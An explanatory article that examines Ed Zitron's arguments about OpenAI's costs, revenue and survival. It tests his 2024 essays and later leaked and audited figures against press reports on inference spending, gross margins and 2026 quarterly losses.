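# Ed Zitron on OpenAI's costs, revenues and chances of survival

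## What did Zitron argue in 2024, and on what figures?

OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT, the chatbot whose release in November 2022 started the boom in generative AI (software that produces text, images or code). It sells ChatGPT subscriptions and charges other businesses to use its models. It has spent far more than it has earned, and investors have covered the difference. Since July 2024, the newsletter writer Ed Zitron has argued that this cannot continue because OpenAI costs more to run than it can earn or keep raising from investors.

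Zitron is a publicist who runs the public relations firm EZPR, hosts the podcast Better Offline and writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At. Some of the newsletter is free, and the rest requires a subscription of $7 a month or $70 a year. According to his profile page, *About Where's Your Ed At*, the newsletter has 105,000 subscribers and he previously worked in games journalism. Near the start of *How Does OpenAI Survive?* (July 2024), his first long essay on the company's finances, he wrote that he was "neither an engineer nor an economist" and had no privileged information. He worked from public data and other people's reporting, and most of his 2024 figures came from the technology news site The Information and the New York Times.

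### The financial terms

Training is the computation that builds a model, and a company pays for it before the model brings in revenue. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model each time someone uses it. Both use compute, meaning chips and cloud services.

Suppose a small chatbot company has annual revenue of $100 million. It spends $50 million on inference for paying customers and $10 million on support and card fees. That $60 million is its cost of revenue, the cost of delivering what it sold, and it leaves a gross margin of 40%. The company spends another $20 million on inference for free users but books it under marketing, so its cost of revenue excludes that inference. Training takes $50 million, and staff and offices take $30 million. Total costs are $160 million, and the operating loss is $60 million.

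Interest of $5 million and a $15 million write-down of an old investment bring the net loss to $80 million. But the write-down uses no cash, and the company paid $10 million of its wages in shares, so its bank balance falls by only $55 million, which is its cash burn. The same year has therefore produced three different "losses". If sales in December came to $12 million, the company can also truthfully advertise annualised revenue (also called run rate) of $144 million, although it took in $100 million that year.

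### "How Does OpenAI Survive?"

To last longer than two years, Zitron proposed in July 2024, OpenAI would have to do five things:

1. Manage its relationship with Microsoft, at once its lifeline and its competitor.
2. Raise more money than any startup in history, and keep raising it at an unprecedented pace.
3. Achieve a breakthrough that cut the cost of building and running its models "by a factor of thousands of percent". (No cost can fall by more than 100%, so he presumably meant many times cheaper.)
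4. Achieve a breakthrough that gave the models entirely new uses, ones that no researcher had yet thought possible.
5. Find that those uses created new jobs and automated existing ones, on a scale that justified the spending on infrastructure.

Zitron based the second condition on figures from The Information, where Amir Efrati and Aaron Holmes had just estimated that OpenAI could lose "as much as $5 billion" in 2024 and would need more cash within about a year. They put the rent for Microsoft's servers at nearly $4 billion, training and data at up to $3 billion, and the company's 1,500 or so staff at about $1.5 billion. The newsletter item *AI Leadership Makes for a Difficult Balance Sheet* gives total costs of $8.5 billion and revenue of $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion. The loss is $5 billion at the bottom of the revenue range and $4 billion at the top. Zitron mistakenly wrote that the $5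 billion loss assumed revenue at the higher end, and that things could get worse.

The biggest input, the $4 billion, was also uncertain. It came from one person who knew the cluster of servers that OpenAI rented, according to a passage from The Information that the software developer Willison (2024) posted on his blog. The cluster had the equivalent of 350,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and about 290,000 of them were running ChatGPT. By October reporters had seen OpenAI's own projections, and TheWrap's *Four Truths About OpenAI’s Wild Financial Position* listed a rather different set of costs that led to the same loss.

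| 2024, in billions of dollars | The Information, July estimate | OpenAI's projections, in TheWrap |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | nearly 4 | 2 |
| Training | up to 3, with data | 3 |
| Data | (in training) | 0.5 |
| Staff | about 1.5 | 0.7 (salaries) |
| Payment to Microsoft out of revenue | none listed | 0.7 |
| Other costs | none listed | about 2.1 (implied) |
| Revenue | 3.5 to 4.5 | 4 |
| Loss | 4 to 5 | 5 |

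The two columns show the same cash need for OpenAI but differ on whether it lost money by serving people. If inference cost $4 billion, it used up all the revenue before any spending on training or salaries. If it cost $2 billion, it used half. The Information later reported an unaudited result for the year close to both columns, with about $4 billion of revenue and a $5 billion loss before stock pay, according to the forum post *OpenAI lost $5 billion in 2024*.

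Zitron reasoned from the $5 billion that OpenAI needed at least that much new capital every year. It had raised $11.3 billion. Another $5 billion a year would take it past the $22.2 billion that the office-rental company WeWork raised in its lifetime (nearly half of it debt) in a little over two years, and past Uber's $25 billion in under three. WeWork was his example of what happens when a wealthy backer, here the Japanese investor SoftBank, keeps funding a bad business.

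Uber was the harder case for his argument, since it burned about $25 billion and still became profitable. He gave several reasons why OpenAI could not count on the same outcome. Uber raised most of its money between 2016 and 2019, when interest rates were low. It sold something anyone could understand, an alternative to taxis, which many people disliked. Its investors always expected to sell their shares on the stock market, whereas Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in 2023 that his company's structure ruled out a listing. The points about interest rates and listing concern whether investors are willing to fund the company, and either could change without any change in the product.

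Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and agreed to invest $10 billion more in 2023, but a significant portion of the later sum consisted of credits for Azure, Microsoft's own cloud service. Zitron compared this to an airline investing in a company by giving it air miles. In exchange, Microsoft could reportedly take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its investment. It could also sell OpenAI's models to its own customers, and it was building a competing model. Zitron concluded that Microsoft would benefit whether OpenAI survived or failed, but acknowledged that neither company had published the terms.

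His remaining conditions depend on his judgment that the transformer, the neural network design used by ChatGPT and its rivals, was near its limits. He wrote that the next generation of models would need four or five times as much training data as GPT-4, at a time when publishers were blocking access to their data. Rival companies had trained similar models on similar data, which pushed prices down, and American power grids could not expand fast enough. Reuters had reported that OpenAI was working on a system called Strawberry with advanced reasoning abilities. Zitron considered success "very, very unlikely" and doubted that the system would rescue OpenAI's finances even if it succeeded.

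Several of the essay's claims are definite enough to check:

- OpenAI would need money soon. If it had $4.5 billion in the bank, it would have to raise between $2 billion and $10 billion within 12 months. If it had less than $1 billion, it would need $5 billion within three to six months, and he thought the shorter deadline more realistic.
- It would need $20 billion over two years "to even stay in the game", and another $20 billion to get any further.
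- It would manage one more "huge, industry-defining round". Doing so multiple times was possible but "very, very unlikely", and so was revenue growth of hundreds of percent every year.
- It needed sales of more than $10 billion a year to survive. He did not believe that generative AI could do the kind of work, such as automating chunks of the economy, that would bring in so much.
- He saw "no signs" that transformers could do significantly more than they already did.

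Zitron introduced the $20 billion figure as the number he would pick "if I had to just choose", and did not derive it. He added that OpenAI would have to absorb 5% to 10% of all startup funding, forever. By his own numbers, the share is only about 3%, since $20 billion over two years is $10 billion a year and startups raised $299.2 billion in 2023.

Zitron hedged more in the essay than its reputation might suggest. "What I am not saying is that OpenAI will for sure collapse," he wrote, and he allowed that the company might have more cash, lower costs or better research than outsiders knew. But he also wrote, without qualification, that there was "no path to profitability". These statements are consistent only if his forecast is read as conditional. He said every route he tried ended with "it can do it if it does something that has never happened." On that reading, OpenAI's survival past July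 2026 would refute him only if the company had survived without doing the unprecedented things on his list.

### "OpenAI Is A Bad Business"

Two months later the New York Times obtained documents that OpenAI had shown to potential investors. The documents projected revenue of $3.7 billion for 2024, $11.6 billion for 2025 and $100 billion for 2029, according to *OpenAI sees $5 billion loss in 2024 and soaring sales* (Ma, 2024). OpenAI was expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024, not counting pay in shares. The Times text in RightsTech's *OpenAI Is Growing Fast and Burning Through Piles of Money* (2024) credits that figure to a financial professional who had reviewed the documents, and CNBC confirmed it separately.

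At the start of October 2024, Zitron wrote in *OpenAI Is A Bad Business* that OpenAI "spends $2.35 to make $1". Revenue of $3.7 billion plus a loss of $5 billion means costs of $8.7 billion, or $2.35 for each dollar of revenue. He calculated that at the same ratio, revenue of $11.6 billion the following year would cost more than $27 billion to generate, and that OpenAI would still lose $2 billion even if it halved those costs.

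This argument depends on costs rising in step with sales. Zitron called the ratio OpenAI's "cost of revenue", but the $8.7 billion covers all the company's costs, including training and salaries. According to the breakdown in TheWrap, the costs that clearly grow with use or sales are inference and the payment to Microsoft, which total $2.7 billion. If those had grown as fast as revenue and all other costs had stayed the same, total costs for 2025 would have been around $14 billion. Training costs were going to rise too, and Zitron expected the next models to cost much more than GPT-4. But OpenAI's managers decide how much to spend on training, and that amount doesn't automatically rise with subscription sales.

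Zitron had better support for his narrower claim that serving more people costs more. An ordinary software company can add a customer for almost nothing, while each ChatGPT user needs time on a server. The Times reported that OpenAI's fundraising documents indicated that expenses had grown "in tandem with the number of people using its products". Free users made this worse because OpenAI could only hope to convert them to paid subscriptions at that time, whereas Google and Facebook can show advertisements to people who pay nothing and learn more about them with each visit. About 350 million people used OpenAI's services each month and some 10 million paid for ChatGPT Plus, the $20 subscription, so Zitron put the conversion rate at about 3%.

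The October essay also broke down OpenAI's revenue, 73% of which, or $2.7 billion, came from subscriptions. Zitron calculated that ten million people paying $20 a month would bring in $2.4 billion a year, leaving only $300 million from the roughly one million seats that businesses had bought. That is $25 a seat each month, the lowest price OpenAI listed for teams. The estimate is rough because it applies a subscriber count from late in the year to all twelve months. If OpenAI had fewer subscribers in the spring, consumers paid less in total than Zitron assumed, and businesses paid more.

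Zitron calculated that to reach its 2025 target with the same mix of products, OpenAI would have to keep every existing Plus subscriber at a new price of $22 and add another 18.29 million. He did not think it could do this, because most people got what they wanted from the free version, competitors gave away something similar, and 26% of subscribers left within three months, according to research he cited.

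The other 27%, about $1 billion, came from selling access to the models. OpenAI took about $800 million directly and $200 million as its cut of Microsoft's sales of the same models. Zitron regarded this as the most damaging figure, because if generative AI were going to be built into all other software, the revenue should appear here. By comparison, Twilio, which helps businesses send text messages, had revenue of about $1 billion in a single quarter.

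Zitron considered two explanations for the low sales other than weak demand. OpenAI could have been bad at selling to developers, but Microsoft, with its large sales force, was selling only about as much. Or OpenAI could have been charging too little in order to grow, having cut its prices by 99% in two years. He found this more plausible but thought it led to trouble anyway, since prices would have to rise and customers who had built products on cheap access would leave. Neither explanation addresses the possibility that the market was young. Two years after ChatGPT's release, low sales are little evidence of weak demand unless one also knows how fast they are growing.

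Zitron believed OpenAI's growth was already slowing and would "slow dramatically" in the new year, partly because its annualised revenue had barely moved since June. Total monthly revenue rose from about $283 million in the June reporting to $300 million in August. An extract from the same documents, which Willison (2024) posted in September, showed that August revenue was more than three times its level a year before, so the case for a slowdown relied on figures from one summer.

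Shortly after Zitron published the October essay, OpenAI closed the huge round he had forecast, raising $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. It was the largest venture capital round up to then. He now predicted that OpenAI would need at least as much again by July 2025, and probably $10 billion, at a valuation of $175 billion to $250 billion. If OpenAI did not convert from a nonprofit structure into a for-profit company within two years, the new investment would become debt at 9% interest. "I can't see how this company makes it another two years," Zitron wrote, unless there was a significant change, such as a breakthrough in energy or computing efficiency.

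## What did OpenAI really earn and spend?

Zitron later published two sets of OpenAI's internal figures. The first, published in November 2025, covered its payments to Microsoft, and the second, published in June 2026, was its audited accounts for 2024 and 2025. Both show that OpenAI spent more than it earned, but they conflict on the cost of inference. The accounts also disproved what Zitron had concluded from the payments about OpenAI's revenue.

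### The November 2025 leak

Shortly before the leak, Altman said that OpenAI's revenue for 2025 would be "well more" than $13 billion. Zitron questioned this in *OpenAI Burned $4.1 Billion More Than We Knew*. The Information had reported revenue of $4.3 billion for the first half of the year, and Zitron estimated that the total had reached about $8 billion by the end of September.

The documents behind his next article, *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share*, listed OpenAI's spending on inference on Microsoft Azure and Microsoft's revenue share for each quarter from January 2024 to September 2025. Microsoft's share is 20% of what OpenAI earns from ChatGPT and from selling access to its models. The documents did not cover spending on training.

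| Quarter | Inference on Azure, $ millions | Revenue share paid to Microsoft, $ millions | Zitron's minimum revenue, $ millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2024 | 547 | 77.3 | 387 |
| Apr–Jun 2024 | 748 | 109.5 | 548 |
| Jul–Sep 2024 | 1,005 | 139.2 | 696 |
| Oct–Dec 2024 | 1,467 | 167.8 | 839 |
| **2024** | **3,767** | **493.8** | **2,469** |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | 2,075 | 206.4 | 1,032 |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | 2,947 | 248.3 | 1,242 |
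| Jul–Sep 2025 | 3,648 | 411.1 | 2,056 |
| **Jan–Sep 2025** | **8,670** | **865.9** | **4,329** |

Zitron calculated the last column from the one before it. If Microsoft receives 20% of OpenAI's revenue, dividing its payment by 0.2 gives that revenue. For 2024, $493.8 million divided by 0.2 is $2.47 billion, but the press had reported about $3.7 billion. For the first half of 2025, the method gives $2.27 billion, just over half of the $4.3 billion that The Information reported.

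He put "at least" before these results because Microsoft also pays OpenAI 20% of what it earns from selling OpenAI's models, along with a share of Bing's revenue. The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* cites a TechCrunch report that the leaked payments were what remained after Microsoft subtracted what it owed OpenAI. The Decoder's table, which credits the Financial Times for the calculation, also labels the revenues as minimums.

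Suppose OpenAI sells $1,000 million of its products and Microsoft sells $400 million of OpenAI's models. OpenAI owes Microsoft $200 million and Microsoft owes OpenAI $80 million, so OpenAI pays a net $120 million. Dividing that by 0.2 gives $600 million, far below what OpenAI earned.

The figures for 2024 fit this explanation well. OpenAI had projected that it would pay Microsoft about $700 million out of revenue and receive about $200 million from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models. The difference is $500 million, close to the leaked payment of $493.8 million.

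The figures match less well for 2025. A 20% share of the $4.3 billion in revenue for the first half of the year is $860 million, which is $405 million more than the leaked payments for that period. Microsoft paid OpenAI only $303 million in all of 2025, according to the audited accounts that Zitron later saw. If that is the money Microsoft subtracted, it is too small to explain the difference. Some of OpenAI's revenue may have been exempt from the share, but nobody has documented this.

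A minimum cannot show that revenue was low, but Zitron still wrote that he could not "see a path" for OpenAI to reach $13 billion in 2025. The only way he could think of to reconcile the numbers was "some sort of creative means" of measuring annualised revenue. A company can raise its annualised revenue by basing it on its best 30 days, and an OpenAI spokesperson had given CNBC an annualised figure of $10 billion in June 2025. But the $3.7 billion was revenue for a full year and the $4.3 billion was revenue for a half-year, so the choice of month could not have inflated either figure.

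His inference figures were the bigger news. The Information had reported that OpenAI spent $2 billion on inference in 2024 and that its cost of revenue in the first half of 2025 was $2.5 billion, which Zitron believed was inference. The leaked amounts for the same periods were $3.77 billion and $5.02 billion. If they are right, running the models on Azure cost about as much as OpenAI's revenue in 2024 and 17% more than its revenue in the first half of 2025, before any spending on training or staff.

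Zitron also could not reconcile $8.67 billion of inference spending in nine months with a forecast that OpenAI would burn $9 billion of cash in the year. The two numbers are compatible because OpenAI's revenue also paid for part of its spending. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had told investors to expect about $22 billion of spending in 2025 against $13 billion of sales. That budget was large enough to cover the leaked inference spending and substantial other expenses.

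Zitron discussed the data with a Financial Times reporter before publishing it. Microsoft and OpenAI declined to comment to the newspaper, and neither officially confirmed the figures.

### The audited accounts

Seven months later, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) gave a much fuller disclosure, with the main lines of OpenAI's audited accounts for two years.

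| $ billions | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.7 | 13.07 | 3.5 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 2.5 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 5.2 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 1.7 |
| Total costs | 12.48 | 34 | 2.7 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 | 2.4 |
| Net loss, all holders | 8.84 | 60.35 | 6.8 |
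| Net loss attributable to OpenAI | 5.09 | 38.53 | 7.6 |

Zitron wrote that the Financial Times had "independently verified" the documents. The newspaper's *OpenAI spending hit $34bn last year ahead of planned IPO* says more narrowly that Zitron first shared the numbers with the paper and that people familiar with the matter confirmed them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026) describes the confirmation in the same way. OpenAI declined to comment and had not published audited accounts, as TNW's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* pointed out.

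Some journalists remained cautious, including Garfinkle (2026), who reserved judgment in *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business* because she had not seen the documents herself, although she thought their broad outline was already known. She expected the final versions to come out within months as part of OpenAI's stock market listing, but the company soon postponed the listing until 2027, as Zitron (2026) recounts in *Running Dry*. Still, one of the Financial Times's sources explained why the net loss was so large and did not dispute it, which is good evidence that the figures are real.

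Under OpenAI's old structure, which lasted until late 2025, investors held rights that could convert into shares. American accounting rules treat such rights as something the company owes, so when OpenAI's valuation rose, it had to record the increase in their value as a loss. If an investor's rights grow in value from $1 billion to $3 billion, the company records a $2 billion loss, although no money leaves its bank account.

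The revaluation, which also covered warrants (options to buy shares), came to $41.55 billion in 2025. Adding it to the operating loss of $20.92 billion gives $62.47 billion, and interest and other items reduce the total to $60.35 billion. Subtracting the $21.82 billion assigned to other holders leaves the $38.53 billion in Zitron's report.

The last step is a normal feature of group accounts. A parent company reports the whole loss of each business it controls, then states how much of that loss belongs to the business's other owners. Zitron wrote of the similar entry for 2024, "It's unclear what this means", and described the last step as "removing" costs, but the costs stay in the accounts.

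The Financial Times' source put the revaluation charge at roughly $30 billion, well below $41.55 billion. The smaller figure may exclude other holders' share, but neither article explains the difference. The source did not expect the charge to recur now that OpenAI has become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

Zitron's "nearly 8X" is therefore correct for the growth in attributable net loss, but it is a poor guide to the business. The operating loss, which excludes the revaluation, grew about 2.4 times while revenue grew 3.5 times. Edwards (2026) led with the operating loss in *OpenAI's financials have leaked, showing $21 billion in losses against $13 billion of revenue*.

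The revaluation probably also explains a loss that had puzzled Zitron the previous autumn. Microsoft's filings implied that OpenAI had lost $12 billion between July and September 2025. In *OpenAI Burned $4.1 Billion More Than We Knew*, Zitron added about $3.3 billion of revenue to this, concluded that three months of operations had cost more than $15 billion, and asked where the money was going. The accounts show costs of $34 billion for the entire year. A single quarter is unlikely to have made up almost half of that, so a change in the value of investors' rights presumably accounted for much of the $12 billion.

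The press also reported a much lower loss of $8 billion. According to the Financial Times' source, this figure excludes the revaluation and other non-cash expenses, such as staff pay in shares and computing credits from Microsoft. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) omits the other non-cash expenses from this description, and TNW calls the $8 billion the operating loss. The operating loss, which does not include the revaluation, was $20.92 billion.

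Those two figures differ by about $13 billion, and most of it represents things that OpenAI really used. Microsoft's credits bought computing that OpenAI would otherwise have had to pay for in cash. Those credits run out, and by the end of September 2025 Microsoft had delivered $11.6 billion of the $13 billion it had promised in funding, according to filings that Zitron cited. The $8 billion figure is useful for judging how fast OpenAI was using up its money that year, but it understates what the business cost to run.

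### Testing the leak against the accounts

OpenAI's revenue reached $13.07 billion in 2025, so Zitron was wrong to see no path to $13 billion. His earlier estimate was better. Starting from $8 billion at the end of September, OpenAI needed about $1.7 billion a month for the rest of the year, and the Financial Times reported that it was making $2 billion a month by the end of December. Zitron erred by giving the leaked payments more weight than the revenue other reporters had found. Altman's claim of "well more" than $13 billion was also an exaggeration, at least for the calendar year.

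Zitron reported that SoftBank, an OpenAI investor, paid the company $867 million in 2025, in addition to $303 million from Microsoft, another investor. If OpenAI booked all of that as revenue, the two investors supplied about 9% of the year's total.

The inference figures are harder to reconcile. The accounts divide Microsoft's charges to OpenAI among the four types of cost:

| 2025, $ billions | OpenAI's total | Charged by Microsoft |
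|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | 7.5 | 6.05 |
| Research and development | 19.18 | 10.59 |
| Sales and marketing | 5.73 | 0.53 |
| General and administrative | 1.57 | 0.04 |
| Total | 34 | 17.2 |

Microsoft therefore accounted for half of OpenAI's spending. The leaked inference figure of $8.67 billion is well below the $17.2 billion, but it covers only nine months and already exceeds the $6.05 billion that Microsoft charged under cost of revenue for the full year. The 2024 figures have the same mismatch, with $3.77 billion in leaked inference spending and $2.65 billion in OpenAI's cost of revenue from all suppliers.

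The timing of payments doesn't explain it. Zitron added a note to his November article saying that the amounts followed accrual accounting, which records a cost when a company incurs it, regardless of when it pays.

OpenAI could have booked inference for free users under marketing, as some companies do with free samples. Fortune (2025) reported in December that OpenAI's internal "compute margin" counts only the cost of running models for paying users. The data company PitchBook estimates that inference for free users costs about $2.9 billion and adds that no public disclosure captures it. But Microsoft charged only $0.53 billion under sales and marketing in 2025, so booking free users' inference there can explain very little of the gap on Azure.

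Microsoft charged only $6.6 billion under the other three headings. Even if all of that was for inference, the remaining $2.05 billion of the leaked amount would have to be in research and development. If inference spending in the last quarter was no lower than in the summer, the total for the year was at least $12.3 billion, of which at least $5.7 billion was under research. Both research amounts would be higher if OpenAI counts the revenue share in its cost of revenue, where such a payment would normally go.

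OpenAI's researchers could plausibly have used so much inference, since they have to run models to test them and can use the output as training data. But no published source shows that OpenAI booked inference this way, and Zitron thought that Microsoft's research charges were most likely for training.

The two sets of documents may also mean different things by "inference". There is evidence of inconsistent definitions elsewhere in the reporting on OpenAI:

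- The investor-research site Sacra gives inference costs of $8.4 billion for all of 2025, less than the leak shows for nine months.
- Muppidi, in *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts*, reports a 33% gross margin for 2025, which implies about $8.8 billion of costs where the accounts have $7.5 billion. A separate article in The Decoder calls this margin "adjusted".
- The research group Epoch AI includes both free and paying users in its own estimate of OpenAI's inference costs, and lists marketing separately.

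The older estimates for 2024 also suggest a difference in definition. The Information's first figure, nearly $4 billion, was based on the servers OpenAI rented, and it is close to the leaked $3.77 billion. OpenAI's own projection was $2 billion, and its audited cost of revenue was $2.65 billion. So the high numbers come from the servers or from payments to Microsoft, and the low ones from OpenAI's financial documents. This pattern would make sense if the leak covered all the computing that Azure classed as inference, while OpenAI's accountants divided the same computing by purpose. The leak could also be wrong, since the confirmation the Financial Times obtained in June 2026 was for the audited figures.

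Microsoft's public filings support the overall scale of the payments. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including the revenue share, and OpenAI still owed it $6.0 billion at the end of that year, according to Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. The next quarter alone brought in $10 billion, which was about 11% of Microsoft's revenue and more than it made from Xbox, according to Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. The figure of $17.2 billion for calendar 2025 looks reasonable beside these amounts. But the totals combine computing with the revenue share, so we can't tell from them how much went on inference.

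Zitron's claim that inference consumes all of OpenAI's revenue depends on the November documents and on counting everything labeled inference in them as a cost of serving customers. In the audited accounts, revenue exceeded the cost of revenue in both years, and research and development was the largest expense.

### The 2024 estimate

In the accounts, the attributable net loss for 2024 was $5.09 billion, close to the $5 billion loss that Zitron and many others had cited. The match is largely a coincidence, because the two figures leave out different things. The estimate excluded staff pay in shares, and the net loss excludes $3.74 billion assigned to other holders.

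The operating loss, which includes both, was $8.78 billion. Total costs were $12.48 billion, so OpenAI spent $3.37 for each dollar of revenue, compared with $2.35 in Zitron's October 2024 essay.

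## Do OpenAI's losses shrink as it grows?

OpenAI's losses have grown in dollars but have mostly shrunk as a share of revenue. In the audited accounts, the operating loss fell from 237% of revenue in 2024 to 160% in 2025. Zitron argued in August 2026 that growth cannot rescue the company, because "the more money OpenAI makes, the more its services cost". He has made three versions of this claim:

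- OpenAI loses money on its customers. In September 2025 he wrote that the average user of a generative AI company costs far more in compute than the company earns from that user.
- Inference as a whole costs more than OpenAI's entire revenue. On a podcast that November he put it at "two or three times" revenue, before training.
- OpenAI's total costs, including training and salaries, keep rising with its revenue, so it never reaches a profit.

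A company can eventually cover even a huge training bill if its average customer is profitable and its sales grow faster than the bill. If it loses money on its average customer, it runs out of cash faster as it grows.

### The gross margin dispute

The journalist Garrison Lovely centered his case against Zitron on this distinction in *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case*, which Obsolete published days after Zitron released the audited figures. Lovely calculated from those figures that OpenAI's gross margin was 28% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. He concluded that OpenAI earns more from its users than it spends serving them, and that most of its other costs come from research.

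The changes between the two years support Zitron. Revenue rose by $9.37 billion and cost of revenue by $4.85 billion, so each extra dollar of sales cost about 52 cents to deliver. Spending on research, marketing and administration rose by $16.65 billion, which is why the operating loss more than doubled.

Nick Heer pointed out in *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, on his blog Pixel Envy, that in April 2026 Zitron was still disputing OpenAI's 2025 revenue. That mistake probably also led to the podcast claim, since the leaked inference spending for the first nine months of 2025 was twice the minimum revenue Zitron had calculated. Heer was also wrong to write that OpenAI's operating loss was shrinking, since it was shrinking only as a share of revenue.

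According to Obsolete, Zitron then argued that training should count toward gross margin, which Lovely called moving the goalposts. That criticism is only partly fair, because Zitron had complained in 2025, in Where's Your Ed At's *Why Everybody Is Losing Money On AI*, that Altman could call inference profitable only by leaving out training, staff and marketing. But Zitron also wrote there that it was "not profitable to provide model inference", which is the claim Lovely was testing.

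Readers who defended Zitron in the comments on Lovely's article raised a better objection, that OpenAI may count some inference costs as marketing. The Information reported in April 2026 that some AI startups do this, which improves their gross margins. The evidence on OpenAI's own practice conflicts. Lovely quoted The Information as saying that OpenAI includes free users' inference costs in its cost of revenue by default. Epoch AI inferred from a jump in reported marketing costs that OpenAI had counted those inference costs as marketing in the first half of 2025.

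Epoch AI cites reporting that OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on inference in 2025, about $4.5 billion of it for paying users, which leaves roughly $4 billion for free users. To estimate how large the error could be, the table adds that $4 billion to the audited cost of revenue. It also shows the results under two harsher assumptions.

| Assumption for 2025 | Cost of serving users, $ billions | Margin |
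|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue includes all inference for users | 7.5 | 43% |
| Free users' inference is extra | 11.5 | 12% |
| All sales and marketing is inference for users | 13.2 | −1% |
| All inference in the Azure leak was for users | 13.8 | −5% |

The last row uses the earlier full-year estimate of at least $12.3 billion and adds the $1.45 billion of cost of revenue from suppliers other than Microsoft. Both harsh assumptions are unrealistic, since OpenAI also pays for advertisements and salespeople, and its researchers run models too. Even with both assumptions, costs come to about $19 billion, or 1.45 times revenue. So inference did not cost two or three times revenue in 2025, and OpenAI probably made money on its average customer before research and overheads.

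OpenAI certainly loses money on some subscribers. Altman said in early 2025 that the $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan was unprofitable because people used it more than he had expected. By August 2026, according to Zitron, a $200 subscription allowed up to $14,000 of use a month at list prices. If list prices were four times the cost of computing, a subscriber who used the full allowance would still cost OpenAI $3,500 a month. The research firm SemiAnalysis made that assumption, which DSHR's Blog (2026) considers implausible, and found that the gross margin on a subscriber who used a quarter of the limit was −25% at best. Subscriptions can make money overall only if enough people use much less than their limit.

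### Does training ever stop?

Altman and Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, have both argued that each model pays for itself. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $2 billion the next year, after inference costs. If the company spends $5 billion that year on training a successor, it reports a loss of $3 billion, although the first model made a profit of $1 billion. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* points out that Amodei's version of the example depends on each model earning twice its training cost and on customers paying enough for each improvement.

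Epoch AI tested the idea on GPT-5, which was OpenAI's main model from August to December 2025. It estimated that all of OpenAI's products brought in about $6 billion over those four months and that inference cost $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of $2 billion. Staff, marketing and administration used up nearly all of that, before counting research or Microsoft's revenue share. In the four months before the launch, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 did not recover its development costs, partly because competitors caught up within months.

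Epoch AI acknowledges that its choice of four months of research is somewhat arbitrary. Some of that work will also benefit later models. Still, the result supports Zitron's view that training is a continuing cost of this business. If customers leave whenever a competitor has a better model, OpenAI cannot stop training and rely on its gross profit.

But a continuing cost can rise more slowly than sales. OpenAI spent $2.11 on research for every dollar of revenue in 2024 and $1.47 in 2025. At the 2025 gross margin, it would have needed about $62 billion in revenue, nearly five times its actual revenue, to cover that year's research, marketing and administration. Growth could therefore make OpenAI profitable, but only if it limited that spending while its sales multiplied.

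### The first three quarters of 2026

The quarterly results for 2026 come from press reports on what OpenAI told investors. They use an adjusted operating loss, which leaves out some expenses, so the percentages below are not comparable with those from the audited accounts. The first quarter's loss is from Zitron's *OpenAI Had A Negative 122% Non-GAAP Operating Margin In Q1 2026*, and the later ones are from Dina's (2026) *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

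| 2026, $ billions | Revenue | Adjusted operating loss | Implied costs | Loss as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar | 5.7 | 6.95 | 12.65 | 122% |
| Apr–Jun | 6.7 | 10.1 | 16.8 | 150% |
| Jul–Sep | 10 | 10.9 | 20.9 | 109% |

Zitron can point out that costs rose by more than revenue in both quarters. Revenue rose by $1 billion in the second quarter and $3.3 billion in the third, while costs rose by about $4.1 billion each time. He had estimated from the first quarter's margin that OpenAI would lose over $36.6 billion in 2026, and by September it had lost about $28 billion.

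Zitron's critics can point to the third quarter, when revenue grew 49% and costs grew 24%. If both rates continued, the quarterly loss would peak at about $11 billion at the end of 2026, and OpenAI would make an adjusted profit by the end of 2027. By then it would need more than $50 billion in revenue a quarter. OpenAI's own projections are less optimistic. According to figures from The Information that Zitron cites, the company expects to use up $51 billion of cash in 2029 and its cash flow to turn positive in 2030.

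Growth then stalled. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for. Insiders blamed the poor reception of the GPT-6.2 model and customers who had not increased their spending. At that rate, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $12.5 billion. If costs rose by $4.1 billion again, the loss would also be $12.5 billion, a new high in dollars but the lowest of the year as a share of revenue.

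Landymore also gives an operating loss of $13.5 billion for the third quarter. That is probably the loss before adjustments, because the $10.9 billion in Dina's article is explicitly adjusted.

Zitron misread one of the 2026 figures. The Information had reported that OpenAI spent $12.1 billion in the first quarter on cost of revenue and on research and development. In August he described this as spending "on compute" and said it excluded salaries and data. Research and development normally includes researchers' pay, and Microsoft's charges made up only 55% of OpenAI's research costs in 2025. The adjusted results also imply total first-quarter costs of only $12.65 billion, which would leave very little for marketing and administration. The $12.1 billion therefore probably includes share-based pay, which companies usually leave out of adjusted results. In November Zitron described the figure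 correctly, but still used it to argue that $11 billion would not pay for one quarter's compute.

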